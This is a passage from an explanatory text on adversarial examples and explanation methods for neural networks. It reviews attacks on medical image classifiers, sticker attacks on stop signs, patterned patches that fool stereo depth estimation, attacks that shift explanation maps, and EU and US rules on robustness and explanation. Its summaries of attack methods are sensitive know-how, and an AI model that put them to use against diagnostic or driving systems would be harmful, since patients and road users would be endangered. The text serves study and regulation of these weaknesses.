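At (1.01, 1.00) the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ gets all the credit. At (1.00, 1.01) the output is also 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1), so x₂ gets all the credit. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also shift all the credit from x₁ to x₂. Shapley values hardly change, from 0.51 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.51. If the network's answer is "yes" whenever f is above 0.5, lowering both inputs by 0.5 would not change the answer, but changing each by 0.01 reverses two of the three explanations.

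The cause is curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For a smooth function and a small change δ, the two effects are roughly

change in output ≈ g·δ

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

The matrix H lists how fast each entry of the gradient g changes as each input changes. An attacker looks for a δ that is nearly perpendicular to g but makes Hδ large. A linear function has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A ReLU network is curved only at the points where units switch on or off, as in the example.

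Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested such attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They altered each photograph in up to 300 steps, following the gradient of a measure of how much its map had changed, and kept only results that the network still labelled correctly. To obtain a usable gradient, they replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search. They attacked maps made with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input. In one example, changing pixels by at most eight brightness levels moved the focus of the maps from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

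Even random changes of eight steps left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in place on average. This figure overstates the visible effect, because the maps kept much the same overall shape. The aimed attacks were far more effective, and integrated gradients were the hardest of the three methods to attack.

Explanations by example had the same weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affected an output, to a classifier of roses and sunflowers. After an eight-step attack, on average only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five. In one case, the explanation for a sunflower changed from other sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network had become more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

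Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly described the network's sensitivity at its own input. The maps differed because the network was sensitive to different pixels at two almost identical inputs. A doctor who uses a map to choose where to take a biopsy would still be misled. A model's builder can also make its explanations misleading without changing the input.

Bhusal and colleagues report that adversarial training makes explanation maps steadier under random noise but worsened output stability, as they measured it, on all three datasets. Their measure is the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the network's output. Because a robust network's output changes less, the ratio can worsen even when the map is steadier. Smoothing an early layer's activations during training improved the measure again. None of these tests used an attack aimed at the explanation, so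 they do not show that a robust network would withstand one.

### When is an adversarial example an explanation?

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input that would have received a different output, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017. To find one for input x and desired output t, a program looks for the x′ that minimises

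distance(x, x′) + c · loss(f(x′), t)

With x′ = x + r, this is the search that Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples, except that the constant c is in a different place.

The formula does not include the correct label, which has to stay the same in an adversarial example but should change along with the output in a useful counterfactual of a photograph. In the invented cat-and-dog classifier, whose score is ear shape + 40 · texture, a typical cat scores 5. The smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero lowers the texture by 0.125 and the ear shape by only 0.003. "It would have been a borderline case with a slightly different texture" is true of the classifier, but the picture still shows a cat. The robust version uses only ear shape, so bringing its score to zero requires changing the ears halfway to those of a typical dog.

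Real robust networks behave similarly. Kaur and colleagues adjusted a photograph's pixels to raise a network's score for another class. With an ordinary network, the result was a grainy version of the original, whereas with a robust one it resembled the other class. Attacks also turned some of Bartoldson and colleagues' test images into recognisable animals of another kind, and these altered images were in effect counterfactuals.

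People can't see the true label of a loan application by looking at it, so the program needs other constraints. The altered application should describe a possible person, keep the same date of birth, and change only a few things that the applicant can influence. If the explanation is meant as advice, the change should also improve the applicant's ability to repay, not just the score.

These constraints can hide a fault. Suppose the nearest approved application differs only in the spelling of the street name. A program that forbids such changes would recommend a higher income, which might also lead to approval, and nobody would learn that spelling affects the decision. An auditor therefore needs the unconstrained search, even though its result is useless as advice to the applicant.

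### Would solving one weakness solve the other?

A model can be readable and still be fragile. Anyone can list the weights of the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, yet a change of two brightness steps per pixel reverses its answer. The classifier has a single score and no superposition, so fragility does not require superposition. An attacker can use the weights to find exactly which change will reverse the answer, and a developer can use the same information to retrain the classifier.

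A robust network can also be opaque. Adversarial training with a small budget would not stop a network from using the hospital's mark on an X-ray if an attacker could not reverse the mark within that budget. The network would resist small changes and still give the right answers for the wrong reason. Its developers would need another method to discover that it was relying on the mark.

Removing superposition is the most plausible way to reduce both weaknesses at once, but the network would then need a separate dimension for every feature, so it would have to use many more units or ignore many features. Gorton and Lewis accept that this trade-off is unavoidable if superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. Accuracy under attack was nearly constant in Stevinson and colleagues' transformers, which suggests that removing superposition from the final layer alone would achieve little.

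Progress on either fragility or inscrutability can help with the other without solving it. Robust training often makes a network's gradients easier to interpret, and a readable network makes it easier to find the patterns an attack depends on. But developers have to test robustness and the faithfulness of explanations separately, because neither is evidence of the other.

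## What goes wrong in medicine and driving

Researchers have carried out most adversarial attacks on networks they trained themselves or downloaded. These experiments show that an attack is possible, but researchers must test a commercial product to learn whether the attack still works against its own cameras and software, and check accident or patient records to learn whether it has harmed anyone. In medicine, nearly all the evidence on attacks comes from research models, while in driving, researchers have also tested production cars. There is no well-documented case of an adversarial example injuring a patient or causing a crash on a public road, although a successful attack might go unnoticed. Ordinary errors in products already in use are better documented.

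### Attacks on diagnostic images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained three classifiers modelled on the best published systems. One was trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in photographs of skin. The table shows their accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02.

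| Images | No attack | Attack using the network's weights | Attack computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The other network had the same architecture as the target, which helps an attack transfer. Finlayson and colleagues argue that a real attacker could often guess the architecture, because most medical classifiers are adapted from a few public ImageNet networks. They also made patches that worked on any image. These patches reduced the target's accuracy to below 10% even when they were computed on the other network.

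The paper's main argument concerns who would gain from an attack. Its cases are hypothetical:

- A dermatologist paid for each operation could alter photographs so that an insurer's network confirms the need for surgery.
- A company testing a cancer drug could alter scans so that a network measuring the tumours reports a good response.
- An insurer could alter mildly abnormal retinal photographs so that fewer patients qualify for an operation it has to cover.

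A cheat could instead submit another patient's image, but retinas and X-rays are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so a program could detect the swap. An adversarial change leaves those identifying details intact. If the cheat alters only borderline cases, even an expert reviewer can hardly prove that the diagnosis is wrong. Medical images are also taken in standard positions and lighting, so the attack doesn't have to work from many angles and in changing light, as an attack on a road sign does. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the imaging device store a digital fingerprint of each image as soon as it is taken, which would expose later edits but not a patch stuck to the lens.

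Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) published the warning in *Science*, in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, noted that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that the article's recommendations could do more harm than good, and that such manipulation resembles the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes. For example, a doctor might adjust a claim because an algorithm has wrongly refused a patient's treatment. Fraud is also possible without using a model's gradients. Some US providers already choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies, which is easier than altering an image.

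Chest X-ray classifiers were still vulnerable in 2026. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to redraw each X-ray so that it looked natural but misled the classifier. On a task with several diseases, the attack reduced the AUC of three networks from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Adversarial training raised one attacked network's AUC from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below its 0.80 on unaltered images.

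Pal and colleagues report that their attack was stronger than projected gradient descent, but this comparison is doubtful. In their test for a single lung condition, projected gradient descent lowered one network's AUC only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas Finlayson and colleagues had used it to reduce the AUC of all their networks to zero, so the settings may have been too weak. A clinician who compared the redrawn X-rays with the originals gave the same interpretation for 95.9% of images in the single-disease test but only 73.8% in the multi-disease test. The attack may therefore have changed the visible signs of disease in about a quarter of the multi-disease images, and a different output for those images would not necessarily be a mistake.

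### Are scanner artefacts as harmful as attacks?

Gabriel and Yusuf argue in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (May 2026) that clinical systems may already be in an "adversarial danger zone" in routine use, even without an attacker. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 600 chest X-rays and tested it on 150. A single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most 0.021, about five of 255 brightness steps, lowered its accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%. They point out that differences in scanner calibration, JPEG compression and faulty transmission change pixels by similar amounts.

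The conclusion does not follow, because changes of equal size can have very different effects. The attack moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, whereas scanner artefacts do not depend on the network's gradient. In a linear classifier for photographs, an aimed change is hundreds of times as effective as a random one of the same size. Gabriel and Yusuf cite other papers for the size of the artefacts, but the accuracy figures come from their attack.

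Artefacts are not purely random, though, and some sharply reduce accuracy. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured how often a network stays correct under random versions of common image faults. Their ResNet-18 was correct on 90.68% of clean tissue images, 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under poor focus and only 40.20% under motion blur. A larger network was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur, at 40.74%. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test a network on the faults of their own equipment, and an attack's success rate cannot replace that test. The single-step attack also probably understates what an attacker could do.

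### Medical products at other hospitals

The most direct evidence on products in use comes from external validation, in which researchers test a finished system on patients from places outside its training data. The chest X-ray networks that learned to recognise the hospital show why such testing matters, but they were research models rather than products in use.

In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven algorithms from five companies that screen for diabetic eye disease, using images from 23,724 US veterans. The algorithms detected between 51% and 86% of patients with the disease. Only two detected a larger share than the human graders who normally did this work. In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested four commercial chest X-ray products on 2,040 patients in Denmark. The products detected between 63% and 90% of collapsed lungs.

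A product can also fail because it rejects the images it receives. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 on a trial of Google's eye-screening network in clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too low in quality to grade. Some nurses took photographs in rooms that were not dark enough.

A simpler model would not necessarily solve the problem. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a regression model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while its developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. The study did not establish how many patients were harmed because staff relied on the model.

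### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known attack on a road sign used black and white stickers meant to make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) photographed the sign from many distances and angles, then searched for one set of stickers that lowered the loss for "Speed Limit 45" on average over these views. They also varied the brightness and cropping digitally, limited the changes to graffiti-shaped areas, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce.

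The stickers worked from all 15 positions in a stationary test, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. In a video taken from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The margin was sometimes narrow. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30.

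Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers they attacked, knew all the weights and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the attack's average success rate at producing the chosen label fell to 70%. A car's camera captures the whole scene, so the car needs a detector, a network that finds the sign in it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) replied that such networks resisted the stickers. Eykholt's group then reported an improved attack that fooled a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system.

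### Tests on production cars

A larger test, presented in February 2025, found that such attacks rarely work on commercial systems. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to keep four popular car models from detecting stop signs and 25-mph signs. They recreated three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', and designed the stickers using two public detectors because manufacturers keep their own networks secret. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, three times each.

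Two of the 30 combinations succeeded every time, and the rest always failed. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks computed on a different network.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason when they showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars they tested still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten independent moments and the stickers work 90% of the time, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. A fake that works only 10% of the time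 has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten such moments.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition and the car that was fooled had it. Differences between the public detectors and the manufacturers' networks probably matter too. But when Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published white-box attacks on research networks as if the system had a memory, some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less.

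The tests took place on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons and at 5 miles per hour, so they do not show what happens at night, in rain or with a dirty camera. At higher speeds a car gets fewer chances to detect a sign, which could help someone trying to hide it. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the tests covered only one model from each of four.

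### Striped patterns and distance

Other attacks make an object seem nearer or farther away than it is. Many robots and some vehicles estimate distance with two cameras side by side. A program finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted, and the distance follows from

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the gap is 0.3 metres, which *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in self-driving systems. A point 10 metres away then shifts by 30 pixels. If it lies on a pattern of stripes that repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well, and they correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

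In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described tests of this weakness on several sensors, algorithms and networks. Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The vehicle behind it then underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Regular patterns such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker. The team tested a real vehicle, but at a closed site, and the announcement gives no error rates. The team also changed the programs that estimate distance so that they detect repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches.

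A plain repeating pattern does not always work. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) report that simple repetition within a patch produced an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. They fooled two research networks and a commercial depth camera, Intel's RealSense, with a small patch only after optimising the spacing of its pattern. Viewing angle also matters, so in *Cheating Stereo Matching*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) covered an entire object with a camouflage texture that misled research networks from different viewpoints. Vehicles with radar or laser sensors can also measure distance without cameras, so an attack on the cameras alone might not change how they drive.

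In the clearest case of harm in driving, which did not involve an attack, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous path whenever the label changed. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Unstable classification and these software rules therefore both contributed to the crash, but the Board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

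### Can clinicians catch a wrong model?

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to notice when a network is wrong, but an expert may not notice that someone has altered an image. In a 2021 study by Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, five radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the manipulated mammograms. Wrong advice also influences experts. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right grade, but only 46% when it suggested a wrong one.

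In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians to reject bad advice from a model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Some of the models advising the clinicians were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps, which for the biased models marked regions unrelated to the diagnosis.

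| Help from a model | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased models did far more harm than the heat maps offset. With a biased model, the heat maps' apparent benefit was 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that such models could be systematically biased, so training might improve the result. The clinicians also judged written cases, with no patient to examine and no feedback on their answers.

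A later trial by Drew Prinster and colleagues, published in 2024, compared two kinds of explanation. One marked the suspicious region on the chest X-ray, and the other showed a similar image from an earlier case. When the advice was right, the 220 physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with marked regions and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Marked regions were more persuasive, but they improved accuracy over similar images only when the advice was right.

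In a 2024 study by Tirtha Chanda and colleagues, 116 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma. Advice from a network raised their accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations in terms that dermatologists use raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant gain, but increased their confidence and their trust in the network.

### Should medicine use systems that nobody can explain?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations give doctors and patients false reassurance. A heat map marks a region without showing what in it mattered, so doctors tend to assume the network used the feature they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations help developers find faults, but want hospitals to rely on thorough validation when treating individual patients.

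The trials support part of this view. Chanda and colleagues found that confidence rose without a significant gain in accuracy, which is consistent with false reassurance, although the network in their study was usually right. Jabbour and colleagues found that heat maps failed to protect clinicians from a biased model, but saw no sign that the maps made matters worse.

Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard defended interpretability in 2022 by arguing that a system benefits patients only through what doctors and patients do with its output. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore lead to better treatment than a more accurate one that they misuse or ignore. This argument supports readable models, such as those Rudin recommends, more strongly than it supports heat maps added to opaque ones. It depends on a claim about doctors' behaviour that trials could test,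 but the trials above did not include a readable model.

Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy can be enough to justify using a diagnostic program, even if no one can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding its effects. Other treatments seemed sound in theory but proved useless or harmful in trials. If medicine accepts a drug because careful tests show that it works, London sees no reason to demand more of a diagnostic program. He would limit each system to the specific task for which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

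In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers led by Kristina Lång randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is standard, or with the help of a commercial neural network. The network scored each mammogram and marked suspicious areas, but did not explain its scores. The researchers reported in 2025 that readings with the network found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard readings. They also reported a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work.

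The comparison with drugs is limited because a network's accuracy can change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff take the pictures, while a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital. London's argument therefore supports using a system only where its tested accuracy still holds, and hospitals need to keep checking that it does. A trial like the Swedish one also does not measure resistance to manipulation, because no one in it had a reason to alter the images. An insurer that lets a network approve operations would need a separate test in which someone tries to fool the network.

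## What the law requires of such systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require developers to protect some systems against adversarial examples, but not before December 2027. People in the EU and the United States already have rights to an explanation of certain decisions. Neither jurisdiction has a general rule that the model itself must be readable.

### Robustness under the AI Act

The Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product in Annex I, such as a medical device.

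Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, and developers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resilience to both errors and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) tries to match the legal terms to the technical ones and finds shortcomings in the provisions.

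The law does not specify a number, a norm or a perturbation budget for "appropriate". Its general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", but a dermatologist who alters photographs to get an operation approved is an authorised user of the insurer's system. It is therefore unclear whether that duty covers the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described.

Developers can meet a duty to test for attacks, make them less likely to succeed and watch for them in use, but not a duty to rule them out, since even the most robust image classifiers still make errors under attack. The law's wording seems to allow for this, because detection and response count as well as prevention. The digital fingerprints that Finlayson and colleagues suggested for medical images would be one such measure.

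### Postponed dates and missing standards

Articles 13, 14 and 15 were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The National Law Review places credit assessment under Annex III and medical devices under Annex I.

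Many systems will still be exempt after the relevant date. If a developer has put one unit of a model on the market before then, further units of the same model are exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Cars fall under separate vehicle legislation, and Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The EU plans to add matching requirements to that legislation "in due course".

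The Parliament and Council gave as one reason for the delay the late arrival of technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. A developer who follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. An international standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already describes how to use formal proofs to assess a network's robustness, but it doesn't set a minimum level of robustness.

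A useful standard would have to name the permitted changes, the attack and the lowest acceptable result. Without these details, compliance can amount to little more than paperwork. The guide to *Article 15* from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS lists yes-or-no checks, including whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. A developer could answer yes after running only a weak attack.

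The Omnibus also confirms that a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and the developer's declaration covers the Article 15 requirements. This avoids a second assessment, but someone still has to decide how much protection against adversarial examples is enough.

### American guidance on attacks and medical devices

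In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea and colleagues, a voluntary taxonomy of attacks. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which they occur. Adversarial examples are "evasion" attacks, which happen after training, whereas "poisoning" attacks corrupt the training data or the model beforehand.

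Vassilev and colleagues describe adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion, and note that all of them reduce accuracy or require more computing time. They expect that most organisations will have to accept trade-offs between properties such as accuracy and robustness. A regulator can use their taxonomy to check which attacks a developer has considered, but it does not offer a complete defence against those attacks.

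The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices mainly on evidence of how well they work. Its draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers test on data from sites that did not supply training data, report results by patient group and plan how to monitor performance in use. These steps address failures that external validation has exposed, such as networks that recognise the hospital instead of the disease. The draft also mentions inputs designed to deceive a model among the security threats to consider. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft sets no minimum robust accuracy. Separate final guidance from December 2024 lets developers get specified future updates approved in advance, so they can retrain a network without applying again each time.

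### Explanations for the people using a system

The AI Act separates a developer's duties to the organisation using a system from that organisation's duties to the people affected. Under Article 13, the developer must make the system transparent enough for a bank or hospital, for example, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, gives the opacity and complexity of some systems as the reason for this requirement.

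Article 14 requires the developer to enable the staff who oversee a system to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". The staff must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output.

*Transparency and Provision of Information*, from the appliedAI Institute, lists explainability techniques as one way to meet Article 13. A developer could therefore include an attribution map as evidence of compliance, but supplying the map does not show that staff can use it to catch errors. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, heat maps did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model. A better test of compliance would be to give staff some wrong outputs and count how many they reject.

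### What the Court of Justice requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the EU's highest court decided that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

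In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what the person must be told. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court asked whether she was entitled to more. Its expert thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers.

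The Court of Justice held that she had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and what result it produced. The company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", even if they are complex, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

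In technical terms, the court requires an explanation to be both intelligible and faithful, meaning that it describes the procedure actually applied. Publishing a network's weights therefore does not qualify as an explanation, and neither does a plausible account of some other procedure. The court does not name a test of faithfulness, and the established tests can disagree.

A company cannot refuse access simply because the information contains trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority with access to the model could also run it to check whether the company's explanation is faithful.

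### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies to decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and that significantly affect people in a way they consider harmful. The organisation that made the decision must explain it.

The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questions how much the article adds to the GDPR but concludes that it can still be useful. The article should matter most when a bank employee makes the final decision with the help of a network, because the GDPR right may not apply then.

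Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 under Article 113, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the Article 86 right before then. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover Article 86, since that exemption concerns the whole Act.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. That would require more than naming a few factors, but the article does not define "main elements".

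### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have for decades entitled rejected credit applicants in the US to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

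In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from guidance. In November 2025 it proposed changes to Regulation B, but these concerned other matters, including indirect discrimination.

The commentary does not prescribe one method for choosing the reasons. A lender may, for instance, compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. This works for a traditional scorecard, which gives separate points for each factor. In a network, the effect of one factor can depend on the others, so the lender first has to choose how to divide the score among the factors. The commentary also lets the lender name a factor without saying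 how or why it counted against the applicant.

### One refused loan, two main reasons

Suppose a network computes a risk score and refuses every application with a score above 0. An applicant with no problems scores −3.5. Missed payments add 3. A short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4, but neither adds anything alone. An applicant with all three problems scores 3.5 and is refused.

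Shapley values give missed payments 3 points and the other two factors 2 each, so missed payments are the main reason. A method that removes one factor at a time gives missed payments 3 points and the other two factors 4 each, so missed payments come last. Both methods describe the network correctly, but they divide the joint effect differently. The table shows what happens if the lender runs the network again with one change.

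| Change to the application | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 0.5 | Refused |
| Longer credit history | −0.5 | Approved |
| Lower use of available credit | −0.5 | Approved |

In the United States, the lender could safely name all three factors, because three is within the suggested limit of four. If the network had hundreds of inputs, the lender would have to select among them, and its method of selection could determine which reasons the letter gave. A letter that mentioned only missed payments would name a factor the network used, but it would point the applicant to the one change that would not have led to approval. The lender could defend the letter by citing its selection method, but the applicant could reply that the letter omitted a principal reason.

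If the decision was fully automated and made in the EU, the GDPR applies. A ranking alone, from either method, would probably not be enough, because it does not explain how the factors led to the refusal. The table comes close to the explanation the Court of Justice suggested. The lender could write that the network had counted all three problems, and that either a longer credit history or lower use of credit would have changed the result, but a clean payment record alone would not. Anyone with access to the network can check these statements by running it.

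If an employee made the decision, Article 86 would also require the lender to explain the score's role. The lender would meet the article's wording, and probably BEUC's stricter reading, by adding to its letter how much weight the employee gave the score and what other factors counted.

The lender therefore seems able to give an explanation here that satisfies all three rules, without deciding which attribution method is right. This is harder for a network with many inputs, where the lender has to choose which changes to report. The explanation also would not show that the network uses these factors fairly, or that an applicant who used less credit would be more likely to repay.

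### Three routes to approval

A regulator could approve a system because it performs well in tests, because it comes with explanations, or because people can read the model itself.

Outcome testing measures what patients or customers ultimately need, and it works for opaque systems. The FDA's approach is closest to this. However, a result holds only for conditions like those in the test, and average performance is a poor guide to performance on inputs an attacker has chosen. Regulators can add attacks or certificates to the test, but these cover only specified kinds of change to the input. In lending, outcome testing can also miss wrongful refusals, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

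A right to an explanation helps in those cases. The Austrian customer discovered that the information about her score contradicted the refusal, which no average accuracy figure would have revealed. But the right only helps people who ask for an explanation and can recognise a bad one. If the law accepts any reasonable attribution method, a lender can pick the one that gives the most convenient reasons. Regulators could limit this by requiring lenders to state how specific changes to the input would affect the result, since regulators can check those statements against the model.

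Requiring a readable model ensures that the explanation matches the model, as Rudin argues, because the model is its own explanation. In the loan example, the lender could replace the network with a short list of rules, including one that adds 4 points when an applicant has both a short history and high credit use. The applicant could then see that the two problems count only when they occur together. Readable models usually lose little accuracy on tabular data like the lender's, so the case for requiring them is strongest in lending.

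Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

A readable model can still be inaccurate or easy to manipulate. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, performed poorly despite being much simpler than a neural network. A strict readability requirement for image models could also keep useful systems, such as the network in the Swedish screening trial, out of hospitals.
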